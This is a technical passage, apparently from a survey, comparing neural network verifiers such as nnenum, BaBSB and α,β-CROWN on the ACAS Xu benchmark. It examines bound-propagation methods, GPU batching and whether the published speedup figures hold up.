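Property 9 gives the clearest comparison of two implementations of one method. NNV and nnenum both went through 338,600 paths, but NNV took 37 milliseconds per path and nnenum took 0.26, which makes nnenum 143 times faster. (Bak and his co-authors round this to 150.) The factor reflects every difference between the programs, including NNV's use of Matlab, and not just the changes described above. Neurify's time falls between theirs, as does ERAN's, at 318 seconds with a partition of the input box preset for this property. Enumeration was therefore slower than relaxation and splitting on property 9 when implemented in NNV, but faster when implemented in nnenum.

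### Skipping paths with relaxations

nnenum's poor times on property 1 suggest an obvious improvement, which is to stop following the paths as soon as a rough bound can settle the question. At every unstable neuron, a verifier can either split the set or relax the ReLU, and as Bak notes in his 2020 talk, neither choice is always best. If a relaxation proves that a set is safe while ten of its neurons are still unstable, the verifier may save up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. If it fails, the verifier has done the work for nothing and has to split anyway. A relaxed star is also more expensive to process than an exact one, because of its additional variables.

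*nnenum* (2021) combines the two. It first tries to prove the property with fast relaxations and splits on a ReLU only if they fail. *nnenum* reports that the obvious way of doing this makes the program slower, because the errors cascade. Relaxing one neuron widens the bounds in the next layer, so more neurons appear to be unstable. The program has to relax those as well, which widens the bounds further. By the last layer, the bounds may be too loose to prove the property, and the program repeats the attempt after every split.

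The remedy is to use several levels of precision. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), nnenum combines three types of zonotope with a star set that uses the triangle relaxation. The zonotopes are faster to compute because they need no LPs, but the star set is tighter. nnenum remains complete because, as in Neurify's refinement, no relaxations are left once it has split every unstable neuron.

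With these optimisations, nnenum beat every other entrant on ACAS Xu in the 2020 competition, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This compares nnenum with other programs, not with its own exact mode, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxations on its solve times. The relaxations should help most when the outputs stay far from the unsafe set, as they do for property 1, and least in proofs where the scores nearly violate the property.

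nnenum has since moved closer to the verifiers that rely on bound propagation. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* lists new options for bound propagation in the style of DeepPoly and CROWN and for replacing GLPK with Gurobi. nnenum still entered the ACAS Xu category a year later, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and it still ran on ordinary processors without a GPU.

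## What does branch and bound on a GPU add for networks this small?

With a GPU, a verifier can compute bounds for a thousand boxes of inputs at once and process tens of thousands per second. The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, where α and β refer to two techniques for tightening bounds. On the ACAS Xu networks, it uses the α technique only for difficult instances and does not use the β technique. Without them, its method is close to that of ReluVal and Neurify, but it computes tighter bounds and runs on a GPU.

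### Four choices in every verifier

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, describes verification as a minimisation problem. They add a final layer that gives the network a single output f(x), which is positive when the input x meets the requirement. For property 1, f could be 1,500 minus the clear-of-conflict score. The property holds if the minimum of f over the input region is positive.

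Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems, starting with the whole region. In each round, the verifier takes a subproblem and splits it. For each part, it computes a lower limit on f and evaluates f at one or more points. If the lower limit is positive, the part is safe and the verifier drops it. If f is negative at one of the points, that point is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the part goes back on the list.

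A branch-and-bound verifier has to choose which subproblem to take next, how to split it, how to compute the lower bound and how to look for counterexamples. The table compares the last three choices for four programs. BaBSB is Bunel and colleagues' own verifier.

| Program | What it splits | Lower limit | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs that needed repair too often | Simplex with relaxed ReLUs | Repairing broken ReLUs |
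| ReluVal | The input with the largest gradient times width | Symbolic expressions | Midpoint of each box |
| BaBSB | The input with the best estimated gain | LP with triangle relaxations | Random points |
| α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu | Inputs | CROWN, later α-CROWN | Gradient attack |

### Few subproblems at two seconds each

To choose which input to split, BaBSB tries halving the range of each one and estimates a lower limit for each half with a fast form of bound propagation. It then compares the lower of the two estimates for each input and splits the input where that estimate is highest. If halving one input gives −3 and −1, and halving another gives −2 and −2, it splits the second. After the split, it uses LPs to tighten the limits of the hidden neurons in each half. With 300 neurons and two limits each, this can take up to 600 LPs per box.

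Bunel and colleagues ran BaBSB and Reluplex on a version of the ACAS Xu set with 188 instances, using one processor core. Reluplex settled 79.3% of them within two hours each, and BaBSB settled 98.4% within one hour each. BaBSB reached 79.3% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took. However, BaBSB solved its LPs with the commercial solver Gurobi while Reluplex used GLPK, and Bunel and colleagues warn that Gurobi may be faster.

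Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference in these tests. A simpler version of the program that always halved the widest input performed about as well as another that split ReLUs. Both recomputed their bounds with LPs after each split. Choosing the input carefully mattered much more, cutting the number of subproblems by a factor of ten on a sample of 20 instances. Recomputing the bounds also helped a lot. The version that split ReLUs did far better than Planet, an older verifier that uses the same relaxation and the same kind of split but doesn't rebuild its relaxation.

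This result may not carry over to verifiers that use simple bound propagation, which can't make full use of the slanted constraint from a ReLU split. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the first version of the same work, points out that with input splitting, every subproblem has only simple limits on the inputs.

The tight bounds were slow to compute. BaBSB took an average of 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. Bunel and colleagues concluded that solving LPs was the main bottleneck of branch and bound, and suggested that GPUs might provide tight bounds faster.

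### CROWN works backwards from the output

CROWN, a form of bound propagation from 2018, computes a lower limit on f without an LP. It begins with f as a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces the ReLU with one of two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

If the neuron's weight in the sum is positive, CROWN uses the lower line, and if it is negative, the upper one. In both cases the sum can only become smaller, so it remains a valid lower limit. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats the procedure. When it reaches the inputs, it has an expression for which

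f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box.

Interval arithmetic then gives the exact minimum of this expression over the box.

Neurify works in the opposite direction, carrying expressions from the inputs to the output. Going backwards helps because effects can cancel out before CROWN relaxes anything. If a hidden neuron raises the output along one route through the network and lowers it by the same amount along another, CROWN adds the two effects first, gets a weight of zero, and doesn't need to relax that neuron.

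CROWN requires more calculation than ReluVal. It needs the bounds l and u for every unstable neuron, and it finds them by treating that neuron as the output and working backwards. Calculating all the bounds this way takes about 2.7 million multiplications for an ACAS Xu network, compared with about 150,000 for ReluVal's forward pass.

### Choosing the slope with α-CROWN

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give a much better lower bound on f. One example is f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 3, where a second neuron that is always active can provide the −x/2. ReLU(x) has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with αx and gets f(x) ≥ (α − ½)x.

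| Slope α | Expression | Lower limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x/2 | −1.5 |
| 1 | x/2 | −0.5 |
| 0.75, the slope in Neurify | x/4 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The true minimum is 0, at x = 0, so a slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer. α-CROWN looks for the best slopes by gradient ascent. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as "optimized LiRPA". If it starts at α = 1, the limit is ½ − α, or −0.5. Lowering α raises the limit, so a step of 0.2 leads to α = 0.8 and a limit of −0.3. The program can stop after any number of steps, because every slope it tries gives a valid limit.

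In a real network, each unstable neuron has its own slope, and the program computes the gradients for all of them together, as it would in training. The slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so a better slope early on can narrow the relaxations that follow. An LP can't do this because its triangles use values of l and u that are fixed from the start. Xu and colleagues show an example in which α-CROWN quickly overtakes an LP that uses the initial values. They estimate that computing the bounds this way is ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

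### Split constraints and β-CROWN

When the verifier splits a ReLU, CROWN and α-CROWN treat it as linear in each branch but don't enforce the constraint x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0 that makes it linear, so their lower bounds can be too low. For the neuron in the example, f(x) = x/2 in the active branch, and its minimum for x between −1 and 3 is −0.5, at x = −1. In the inactive branch f(x) = −x/2, and the minimum is −1.5, at x = 3. Both minimums are too low because they occur at inputs outside their branches.

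At this point no unstable neurons are left to split, so the search can't continue. Xu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that ReLU splitting with such bounds is incomplete. To restore completeness, their program solves LPs when it can't make progress otherwise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, remove the need for LPs with a Lagrange multiplier, which brings a constraint into the function to be minimised. In the active branch x is at least 0, so subtracting βx with β ≥ 0 can only make f smaller:

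f(x) ≥ x/2 − βx = (½ − β)x.

With β = 0, the limit over the whole box is still −0.5. With β = ½ it is 0, which is exact. In the inactive branch the program adds βx instead, and β = ½ again gives 0. (In this small example, the right α would have made the split unnecessary. In a deep network some error usually remains for any choice of slopes.)

For a network with many splits, the program subtracts βz for each neuron it has made active and adds βz for each it has made inactive. Each of these neurons has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts the β values together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that the best β values and slopes give the same bound as an LP with the same l and u for the hidden neurons.

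β-CROWN can also recognise branches that contain no inputs. Suppose the verifier assumes that a neuron with input x + 2 is inactive, although x is at least −1. The program adds β(x + 2) to f, and since x + 2 is at least 1 everywhere in the box, the limit rises without end as β grows. As soon as it is positive, the verifier can discard the branch.

### Why a GPU suits bounds better than LPs

A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The simplex method is a poor fit because each pivot depends on the results so far, so two LPs soon need different steps. Bound propagation goes through the same layers in the same order for every subproblem. Only the limits and slopes differ, so a program can stack hundreds of subproblems and process them together with the same matrix multiplications.

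The program by Xu and colleagues takes n subproblems from its list, splits each in two and computes bounds for all 2n parts together. It drops the safe parts and returns the others to the list. For image classifiers, they used n = 200 or 400, depending on the network, and called the LP solver only after the list had reached 12,000 subproblems.

Wang and colleagues compared several such programs on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The table shows averages over 100 instances for the smallest network, with a one-hour limit. The first three programs use the same basic rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

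| Method for the lower limits | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, with LPs as a last resort | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with a newer splitting rule | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

With LPs, each subproblem took about 2.3 seconds. With β-CROWN and the same splitting rule, it took less than half a millisecond, or about one five-thousandth as long. But the average run with β-CROWN also went through 500 times as many subproblems, so it was only about ten times faster overall. (Runs that timed out distort these averages, and Wang and colleagues took the figures for other programs from their authors, so the hardware may differ too.)

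All of these programs split ReLUs because the images have 3,072 inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only ReLU splitting for the same reason. These speedups are therefore weak evidence about ACAS Xu, where a verifier can split the five inputs instead.

### What α,β-CROWN runs on ACAS Xu

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each subproblem as a box of inputs and a list of neurons whose state the verifier has fixed. Input splitting shrinks the box, and ReLU splitting adds neurons to the list. α,β-CROWN can do either, and its developers have published a configuration file for each benchmark.

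MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the settings that the verifier's developers prepared for ACAS Xu in the 2023 competition. CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, includes a very similar settings file whose comments explain some of the options.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Inputs only |
| Subproblems per batch | 1,000 |
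| Bounds at first | CROWN |
| Bounds after a "patience" of 20 | α-CROWN with 10 steps |
| Choice of input | "Naive" at first, later an "enhanced" rule |
| Gradient attack | "After", with 10,000 restarts and a patience of 80 |
| Separate attempt at a proof without splitting | Off |

"Patience" is presumably the number of rounds before the program switches to α-CROWN, which takes more computation. If so, an instance that needs fewer than 20 rounds never uses α-CROWN. When the program does use α-CROWN, it shares slopes between neurons, which according to CAISAR makes the bounds slightly looser but faster to compute.

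The file also sets ten steps for β-CROWN, but that setting should have no effect because input splitting creates no constraints on neurons for the multiplier β to enforce. The theorem about β-CROWN's completeness therefore doesn't apply to these runs. As with ReluVal, a limit that the network reaches exactly can remain unproved.

The value "after" suggests that the program doesn't begin with an attack. That order makes some sense because three quarters of the benchmark's properties hold, so a search for a counterexample usually finds nothing. But SuperSimple's gradient search finds most of the violations, so many violated instances might finish sooner if the attack came first.

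α,β-CROWN also does not seem to need an LP or mixed-integer solver on these networks. In their account of the 2021 competition, Bak and colleagues list four benchmarks on which the program required Gurobi, and ACAS Xu is not among them.

OVAL, a GPU verifier from the University of Oxford, can also split either ReLUs or inputs. For networks with many inputs, it picks a ReLU to split by estimating the effect of several candidates. For networks with few inputs, Bak and colleagues report that it can return to the input splitting of Bunel's group. OVAL computes its bounds with β-CROWN, switches to a tighter but slower relaxation for harder properties, and uses a gradient attack to look for counterexamples. Its entry in the 2021 competition included ACAS Xu and ran on a GPU, but the description omits the batch size and when the attack runs.

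### Cutting away what is already proved

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent times for α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. It builds on the fact that CROWN's expression a·x + c proves the property wherever the expression is positive, even if it is negative elsewhere in the box. The usual procedure uses only the expression's minimum and halves the whole box.

For example, let x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and suppose CROWN shows that f is at least 2x + y − 0.5. The minimum of this bound is −0.5, so it doesn't prove the whole box safe. But any counterexample must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 0.5, so x is at most 0.25 and y is at most 0.5. The verifier can shrink the box to these limits before it continues, which leaves one eighth of the area to check.

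Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It needs only a short formula for each input and resembles the way nnenum shrinks its zonotopes after a split. Their second method, complete clipping, uses the same constraint to tighten the bounds on individual hidden neurons. Like β-CROWN, it uses a multiplier, but it finds the multiplier's best value for one constraint exactly, by sorting the points where the slope of the bound changes. One round took 0.0028 seconds in their test. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for a similar result, even though they stopped it after ten iterations.

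The table shows their totals for the 139 ACAS Xu instances whose property holds. The times include only completed proofs.

| Version of α,β-CROWN | Proofs | Total time (s) | Subproblems | Subproblems per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 138 | 281 | 7,154,387 | 25,500 |
| Relaxed clipping | 139 | 151 | 3,124,100 | 20,600 |
| Relaxed clipping of each half after a split | 139 | 150 | 2,557,715 | 17,000 |
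| Relaxed and complete clipping | 139 | 169 | 1,533,068 | 9,100 |

Relaxed clipping after each split removed 64% of the subproblems and reduced the total time by 46%. The time reduction is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues mark the result without clipping as coming from the 2024 competition, which may have used different hardware. The number of subproblems should depend much less on the hardware.

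On ACAS Xu, adding complete clipping removed even more subproblems but made the runs slower. Each subproblem takes so little time that checking two with rough bounds can be faster than checking one with tightened bounds. But on lsnc, another benchmark in the same paper, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% and was also the fastest version.

Zhou and colleagues also list NeuralSAT, a recent verifier built on the search procedure of SMT solvers. It completed 138 proofs in 1,317 seconds at the 2024 competition, an average of about 9.5 seconds each, compared with 2 seconds for α,β-CROWN without clipping.

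Other recent work uses the ACAS Xu networks with different properties, so its times aren't comparable. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) covers properties that relate several runs of a network to each other. Its verifier, SABRE, solved 67 such instances on ACAS Xu, while two versions that split each run separately solved 9 and 12. SABRE also needed about 30% fewer subproblems.

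### Too little work for a GPU

The 2.7 million multiplications for one ACAS Xu subproblem would take less than a microsecond on a GPU that performs 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second. But starting a GPU kernel, the program that runs a step such as a matrix multiplication, takes several microseconds, and bounding one subproblem requires dozens of kernels in sequence because each layer depends on the one before. A GPU that handled one subproblem at a time would be idle for most of the run. Batching reduces the idle time because 1,000 subproblems processed together need about as many kernels as one.

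Even with batches, arithmetic probably doesn't limit the speed. It should take about half a millisecond for 1,000 boxes, but α,β-CROWN, at 25,500 subproblems per second, took 39 milliseconds per 1,000. Part of the difference comes from α-CROWN, which repeats the calculation for every gradient step, and the total may also include startup. The rest would be time spent choosing splits, managing the list and waiting for operations to start. A faster GPU would do little to shorten these steps.

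The search also can't fill a batch right away, because it starts with a single box. If each round splits every remaining box in two, reaching 1,000 boxes takes at least ten rounds. Many of the easier instances finish before then, so the GPU never runs as much parallel work on them as it was built to handle.

Starting a verifier that uses a GPU can take about 5 seconds, according to Bak and colleagues, while some ACAS Xu instances take less than a second to solve. The competition corrects its scores for this, but an engineer who starts the verifier separately for each instance still has to wait each time. Checking all the instances in one run would avoid most of the delay.

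GPU programs also save time by using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without ReluVal's outward rounding. Of the 2021 entrants, Bak and colleagues list only ERAN as having a guarantee against rounding errors outside the LP solver. ERAN uses 64-bit numbers, which can be 16 times slower than 32-bit numbers on some GPUs, and performs four times as many operations, so its arithmetic can be up to 64 times slower. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but it isn't listed as having this guarantee.

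The clearest way to measure what the GPU adds would be to run the same program with and without one. Xu and colleagues did this with their verifier, but on image classifiers. The MathWorks example, which verifies property 6 of ACAS Xu, uses a GPU if the computer has one and the CPU otherwise. It doesn't report a time for either, but anyone with the software could make the comparison.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the GPU isn't essential here. In the table by Zhou and colleagues, nnenum completed all 139 proofs in 213 seconds without a GPU at the 2021 competition. Three years later, α,β-CROWN took 281 seconds for 138 proofs on a GPU. The two programs ran on different machines and use different algorithms, so we can't tell from these totals how much either processor contributed. Still, a program running on a CPU can match a GPU verifier on networks of this size.

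## Can the speedups reported in the papers be trusted?

The running times in these papers are mostly credible, but the headline speedups summarize them poorly. In their developers' tests, ReluVal and Neurify were faster than Reluplex on all 15 properties, and another group later confirmed that ReluVal is much faster. The size of the speedup depends on how the times are averaged, the time limits, the number of cores and each program's settings.

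Wang and colleagues state in the abstract of the ReluVal paper that ReluVal is 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but in the evaluation they write "up to" 200 times on average. For Neurify, they report a speedup over Reluplex of 5,000 times on average in the introduction and up to 5,000 times in the evaluation. They also report that Neurify is 20 times faster than ReluVal on average. The largest speedups over Reluplex are far higher than 200 and 5,000, at 24,580 times for ReluVal, on property 12, and 148,872 times for Neurify, on property 6.

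### Different averages of the same times

Wang and colleagues don't show how they calculated these averages, but their tables list the time each program took on each property. The table below applies several methods of averaging to those times.

| Method | ReluVal over Reluplex | Neurify over Reluplex | Neurify over ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 200 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean of the 15 ratios | 2,313 | 14,162 | 16 |
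| Arithmetic mean, weighted by number of networks | 216 | 1,568 | 20 |
| Geometric mean of the 15 ratios | 120 | 1,196 | 10 |
| Median of the 15 ratios | 107 | 1,086 | 10 |
| Ratio of total times, all 15 properties | 8.5 | 78 | 9.2 |
| Ratio of total times, properties 1 to 10 | 6.4 | 59 | 9.2 |

A single large ratio can dominate an arithmetic mean. ReluVal settled property 12 in 0.104 seconds, and this one run accounts for 71% of the mean speedup of 2,313. If it had taken one second, the mean would have been 844.

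The arithmetic mean of ratios can also make each of two programs appear faster than the other. Suppose an old program takes 100 seconds on one instance and 1 second on another, while a new program takes 1 second and 100 seconds. Both need 101 seconds in total. The ratios of old to new times are 100 and 0.01, so the new program is about 50 times faster on average. But the ratios of new to old times are 0.01 and 100, so the old program is also about 50 times faster on average. The direction of the ratio also affects the result for the real data. On average, ReluVal took 12% of Reluplex's time on a property, which suggests that it is about 8 times faster, not 2,313 times.

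The geometric mean avoids this problem. It is the 15th root of the product of the 15 ratios, so swapping the programs inverts the result. In the example with two instances, it is the square root of 100 × 0.01, which is 1. Geometric means are also consistent across programs. Multiplying ReluVal's factor of 120 over Reluplex by Neurify's factor of 10 over ReluVal gives Neurify's factor of about 1,200 over Reluplex.

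Weighting each property by its number of networks gives speedups of 216 and 20, close to the published 200 and 20, so Wang and colleagues may have used this method. But it gives only 1,568 for Neurify over Reluplex, which doesn't explain the figure of 5,000. Leaving property 6 out of the unweighted mean would give about 4,500, but there is no obvious reason to do that.

The ratio of total times is the right measure for an engineer who has to check all ten of the original properties. It depends heavily on property 2, which accounted for 66% of ReluVal's total time and which ReluVal checked hardly faster than Reluplex did. Without property 2, the speedup over Reluplex rises from 6.4 to 17 times for ReluVal and from 59 to 379 times for Neurify. The geometric mean or median of the ratios is more useful for predicting the speedup on a new property, but the ratios vary so widely that any single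 figure could be far off.

The ReluVal abstract also reports that ReluVal took 4 hours on one property and Reluplex took more than 5 days. These figures match the totals for property 1, which covers 45 networks. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network, including timeouts, and ReluVal averaged about 5 minutes.

### What the time limits hide

Reluplex reached its time limit on properties 1, 7, 13 and 14, so the speedups for those properties are lower bounds. These bounds depend on the limit, which Wang and colleagues varied between properties. On property 7, Reluplex had 24 hours and ReluVal took 2.6 hours, so ReluVal was at least 9 times faster. If Reluplex had run for 48 hours without an answer, as it did on property 13, the lower bound would have been 18 times.

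Reluplex's time of almost exactly 12 hours on property 8 was probably another timeout, although its developers had reported a violation after 40,102 seconds. On properties 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, Reluplex took between 1.12 and 1.24 times as long in the tests by Wang and colleagues as in its developers' tests. At that rate, it would have needed between 44,700 and 49,900 seconds to find the violation of property 8, which is more than 12 hours. The speedup would have changed little, with ReluVal about 1,100 to 1,200 times faster instead of 1,069. But the table does not show that Reluplex probably failed to answer.

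Different time limits can also make one set of runs look like two. Tran and colleagues reported 111,880 seconds for Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode on property 3, including 73,560 seconds for one network. Yang and colleagues reported more than 56,322 seconds and one timeout, with a limit of five hours (18,000 seconds). Replacing the 73,560 seconds with 18,000 gives 56,320, almost exactly the total Yang and colleagues reported. The two papers also list identical times for Marabou's ordinary mode on properties 3 and 4. They have several authors in common and evidently use the same measurements, so their agreement about Marabou is not independent confirmation.

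### One core against eight or sixteen

Reluplex ran on one core, while ReluVal ran on either 8 or 16 (its paper gives both numbers). If ReluVal kept eight cores busy throughout, its 176,502 seconds on properties 1 to 10 amount to 1.41 million seconds of processor time, compared with 1.13 million for Reluplex. ReluVal may therefore not have been faster in processor time over the ten properties as a whole.

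This calculation understates ReluVal's speedup for two reasons. Some of its cores were probably idle some of the time, and Reluplex's total excludes the extra time it would have needed to finish the cases that timed out. Property 2 also dominates the totals. Dividing the geometric mean speedup of 120 by the number of cores still leaves a factor of 15 for 8 cores, or 7.5 for 16.

Wang and colleagues present parallel processing as one of ReluVal's advantages, which is reasonable for a user waiting for one answer. But properties 1 to 4 account for 163 of the instances in their comparison, and a user with enough memory could run eight copies of Reluplex at once, each on a different network. Reluplex would then finish the whole set much sooner, though no single instance would take less time.

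The comparison between Neurify and ReluVal is similarly uncertain, because the Neurify paper ran Neurify on 8 cores but reused ReluVal's earlier times. If ReluVal really had 16 cores, Neurify's advantage is larger than the published ratios suggest, but if it had 8, the conditions were probably similar.

Yang and colleagues ran all the programs themselves on one computer, with eight processors for each program that had a parallel mode. Their results for Reluplex and ReluVal, on all 45 networks, are an independent check on the ReluVal paper.

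| Property | Reluplex: time (s) | Reluplex: timeouts | ReluVal: time (s) | Speedup | Speedup in the ReluVal paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >462,208 | 17 | 467 | >990 | >30 |
| 2 | >153,292 | 2 | 28,019 | >5.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 28,454 | 0 | 759 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 0 | 56 | 212 | 31 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, ReluVal was at least 22 times faster than Reluplex on the four properties together, compared with 4 times in the ReluVal paper. Reluplex's times are similar in both sets of tests, so most of the change comes from ReluVal running faster. On properties 1, 3 and 4, ReluVal's new times are close to those published for Neurify. Yang and colleagues may therefore have run a newer version of ReluVal with some of Neurify's improvements, though differences in hardware and settings could also have contributed.

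### Fast but wrong

A false counterexample makes a program look fast, because the search ends as soon as the program reports one. Reluplex reported false counterexamples to property 2 on two networks, 4-2 and 5-3. Wang and colleagues left both out of the comparison, which covers 34 networks instead of 36. Including them would have unfairly favored Reluplex over ReluVal by counting two short runs that gave wrong results.

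Later results support the view of Wang and colleagues that property 2 holds on network 4-2, but not that it holds on 5-3. In tests by nnenum's developers, the property held on six of the 45 networks, and 5-3 was not one of them. Reluplex's counterexample for 5-3 may still have been false, but its answer that the property fails there would still be right, because a different input violates it.

Yang and colleagues found another error when they ran Reluplex on property 2. A counterexample to this property must give "clear of conflict" the highest of the five scores, but Reluplex reported an input that gave it the lowest, −0.00, while the other scores were 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20.

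Checking a counterexample takes almost no time, because it only requires running the network once. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes DNNV, a program that runs several verifiers and automatically checks any counterexample they report. A false proof is much harder to detect, because no single input can confirm that a property holds for every input. König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes give different answers for the same instance.

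ReluVal and Neurify protect against rounding errors, which takes time, while Reluplex, Marabou and nnenum do not. Wang and colleagues did not report how much time their outward rounding takes. It is probably a small part of the total, because both programs compute separate lower and upper limits anyway and the rounding changes only the last digits. Programs based on the simplex method, such as Reluplex, have no equally fast protection. The published speedups of ReluVal and Neurify over Reluplex would therefore be slightly larger if Reluplex had the same protection.

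### Settings chosen for the benchmark

Developers usually know how to configure their own program better than other people's, and many chose their program's settings by testing on the ACAS Xu networks. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, is an extreme case. When nnenum was first tested, ERAN's documentation covered only property 9 of the ACAS Xu set. For this property, ERAN used a fixed strategy that split the input region into 6,300 parts and analysed each one separately.

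ERAN took 318 seconds with this setting, but nnenum's developers pointed out that the figure doesn't include the time needed to find the number 6,300. If ERAN's developers had tried ten other partitions, each taking about as long, that would have added another 53 minutes. The 318 seconds are a fair measure of how long ERAN takes once it has a good partition, but a user with a different network or property would have to repeat the search for one.

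Yang and colleagues had to choose settings for other people's programs. ReluVal has one mode that searches quickly for counterexamples but can miss them, and another that is thorough but can be slow. Following its developers' advice, they ran the quick mode first and used the thorough one only when the quick one found nothing. The thorough mode has a "depth" setting for how many times ReluVal cuts the input region before it starts testing for counterexamples. If the depth is too low, ReluVal wastes time on tests that rarely succeed, and if it is too high, ReluVal may keep cutting long after a test would have found a violation.

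The best depth for ReluVal differs between networks, so Yang and colleagues kept the default. They also kept the default settings for how often Marabou divides the input region, and they acknowledge that neither program may have performed at its best. This matters most for property 2, which most of the networks violate. A better depth might have reduced ReluVal's time there considerably. Their own face-lattice method also has such a setting, the layer after which it starts processing polytopes in parallel.

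Testing nnenum on the same benchmark used to develop it risks overfitting. Its developers acknowledged this, but explained that their measurements already took more than five days. They also argued that the ACAS Xu networks resemble other control networks in size and number of inputs. This resemblance is a good reason to expect their improvements to help on such networks, but not to expect the same speedup.

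### What the Leiden tests found

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) criticise two common practices in how researchers compare verifiers. Researchers often test a new verifier on a few benchmarks that they created for that purpose, and they often don't explain why they chose the programs they compare it with. As a result, several programs can each have a claim to be the best without anyone having compared them directly.

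Part of this criticism does not apply to the ACAS Xu benchmark, because most of the later developers used networks and properties that Reluplex's developers had published. Wang and colleagues, however, added five properties of their own. Without these, the geometric mean speedup over Reluplex falls from 120× to 52× for ReluVal and from 1,196× to 624× for Neurify.

König and colleagues ran their own tests on 79 image-classification networks from earlier research, with 100 images for each network. They tested whether small changes to an image could change the network's classification. They used the verifiers' default settings because a typical user would probably do the same. Each CPU verifier had one core, 3 gigabytes of memory and one hour per instance.

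The table shows results for networks that use only ReLUs, with 2,500 instances each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. BaBSB is the branch-and-bound program by Bunel's group, and VeriNet combines symbolic bounds with a gradient search for counterexamples. The average times cover only instances that at least one of the five programs settled.

| Verifier | MNIST: settled | MNIST: average time (s) | CIFAR-10: settled | CIFAR-10: average time (s) |
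|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 | 841 | 500 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 | 76 | 3,337 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 | 400 | 2,153 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 | 915 | 235 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 | 307 | 2,924 |

No program was best on both sets. Neurify settled the most CIFAR-10 instances but fewer than half as many MNIST instances as VeriNet, and nnenum went from a close second place to last place. Programs with lower totals often settled instances that the leader could not. On CIFAR-10, running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each settled 963 instances, more than either program settled in a full hour. A single speedup factor between two verifiers would not show that their ranking can change with the benchmark, or that each may settle instances the other cannot.

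In these averages, König and colleagues also counted an hour for every instance that a program failed to settle, and many of these failures had nothing to do with speed. On CIFAR-10, each program stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, mostly because it couldn't handle the network's structure or for unspecified reasons. nnenum ran out of memory on another 1,024. Most of the MNIST instances that Neurify failed to settle involved images in a format that it doesn't accept. The results are therefore a better guide to what a user can expect from the published software than to how good the underlying algorithms are.

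The study didn't include the ACAS Xu networks, and its ranking probably doesn't carry over to them because image networks have far more inputs. nnenum's poor result on CIFAR-10, for instance, is no reason to doubt its short times on networks with five inputs. The findings about evaluation apply more generally and support reporting results for each instance and running all programs under the same conditions, as the annual competition does. But König and colleagues point out that competitors can adapt their programs to the benchmarks in advance, so even the competition's results may be better than what an ordinary user would get.

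König, Bosman and colleagues also question direct comparisons between CPU and GPU programs. A verifier that needs only one core can work on 32 instances at once on a 32-core machine, while a GPU verifier typically uses the whole GPU for one instance. An earlier version of their study, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, estimated that renting a 32-core machine with a GPU costs about 1.4 times as much as renting one without. The 2024 version used cloud prices to give each type of program the same budget, which meant dividing the GPU programs' time limit by 46.9. This factor is much larger than 1.4 presumably because each CPU program used only one core, and 32 × 1.4 is about 45.

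Even with this much shorter limit, the GPU programs were the most cost-efficient in many categories. On the MNIST networks, however, Marabou had the most instances that no other program could settle. König and colleagues call this comparison illustrative, because it depends on rental prices and several assumptions about equivalent hardware.

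## What do runs on the same hardware show?

At VNN-COMP 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances on cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. A typical instance took them between one and three seconds, not counting startup. The organisers have run every program themselves since 2021, with the same instances and time limit for each. This avoids many of the problems with developers' own comparisons.

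### Machines of similar cost

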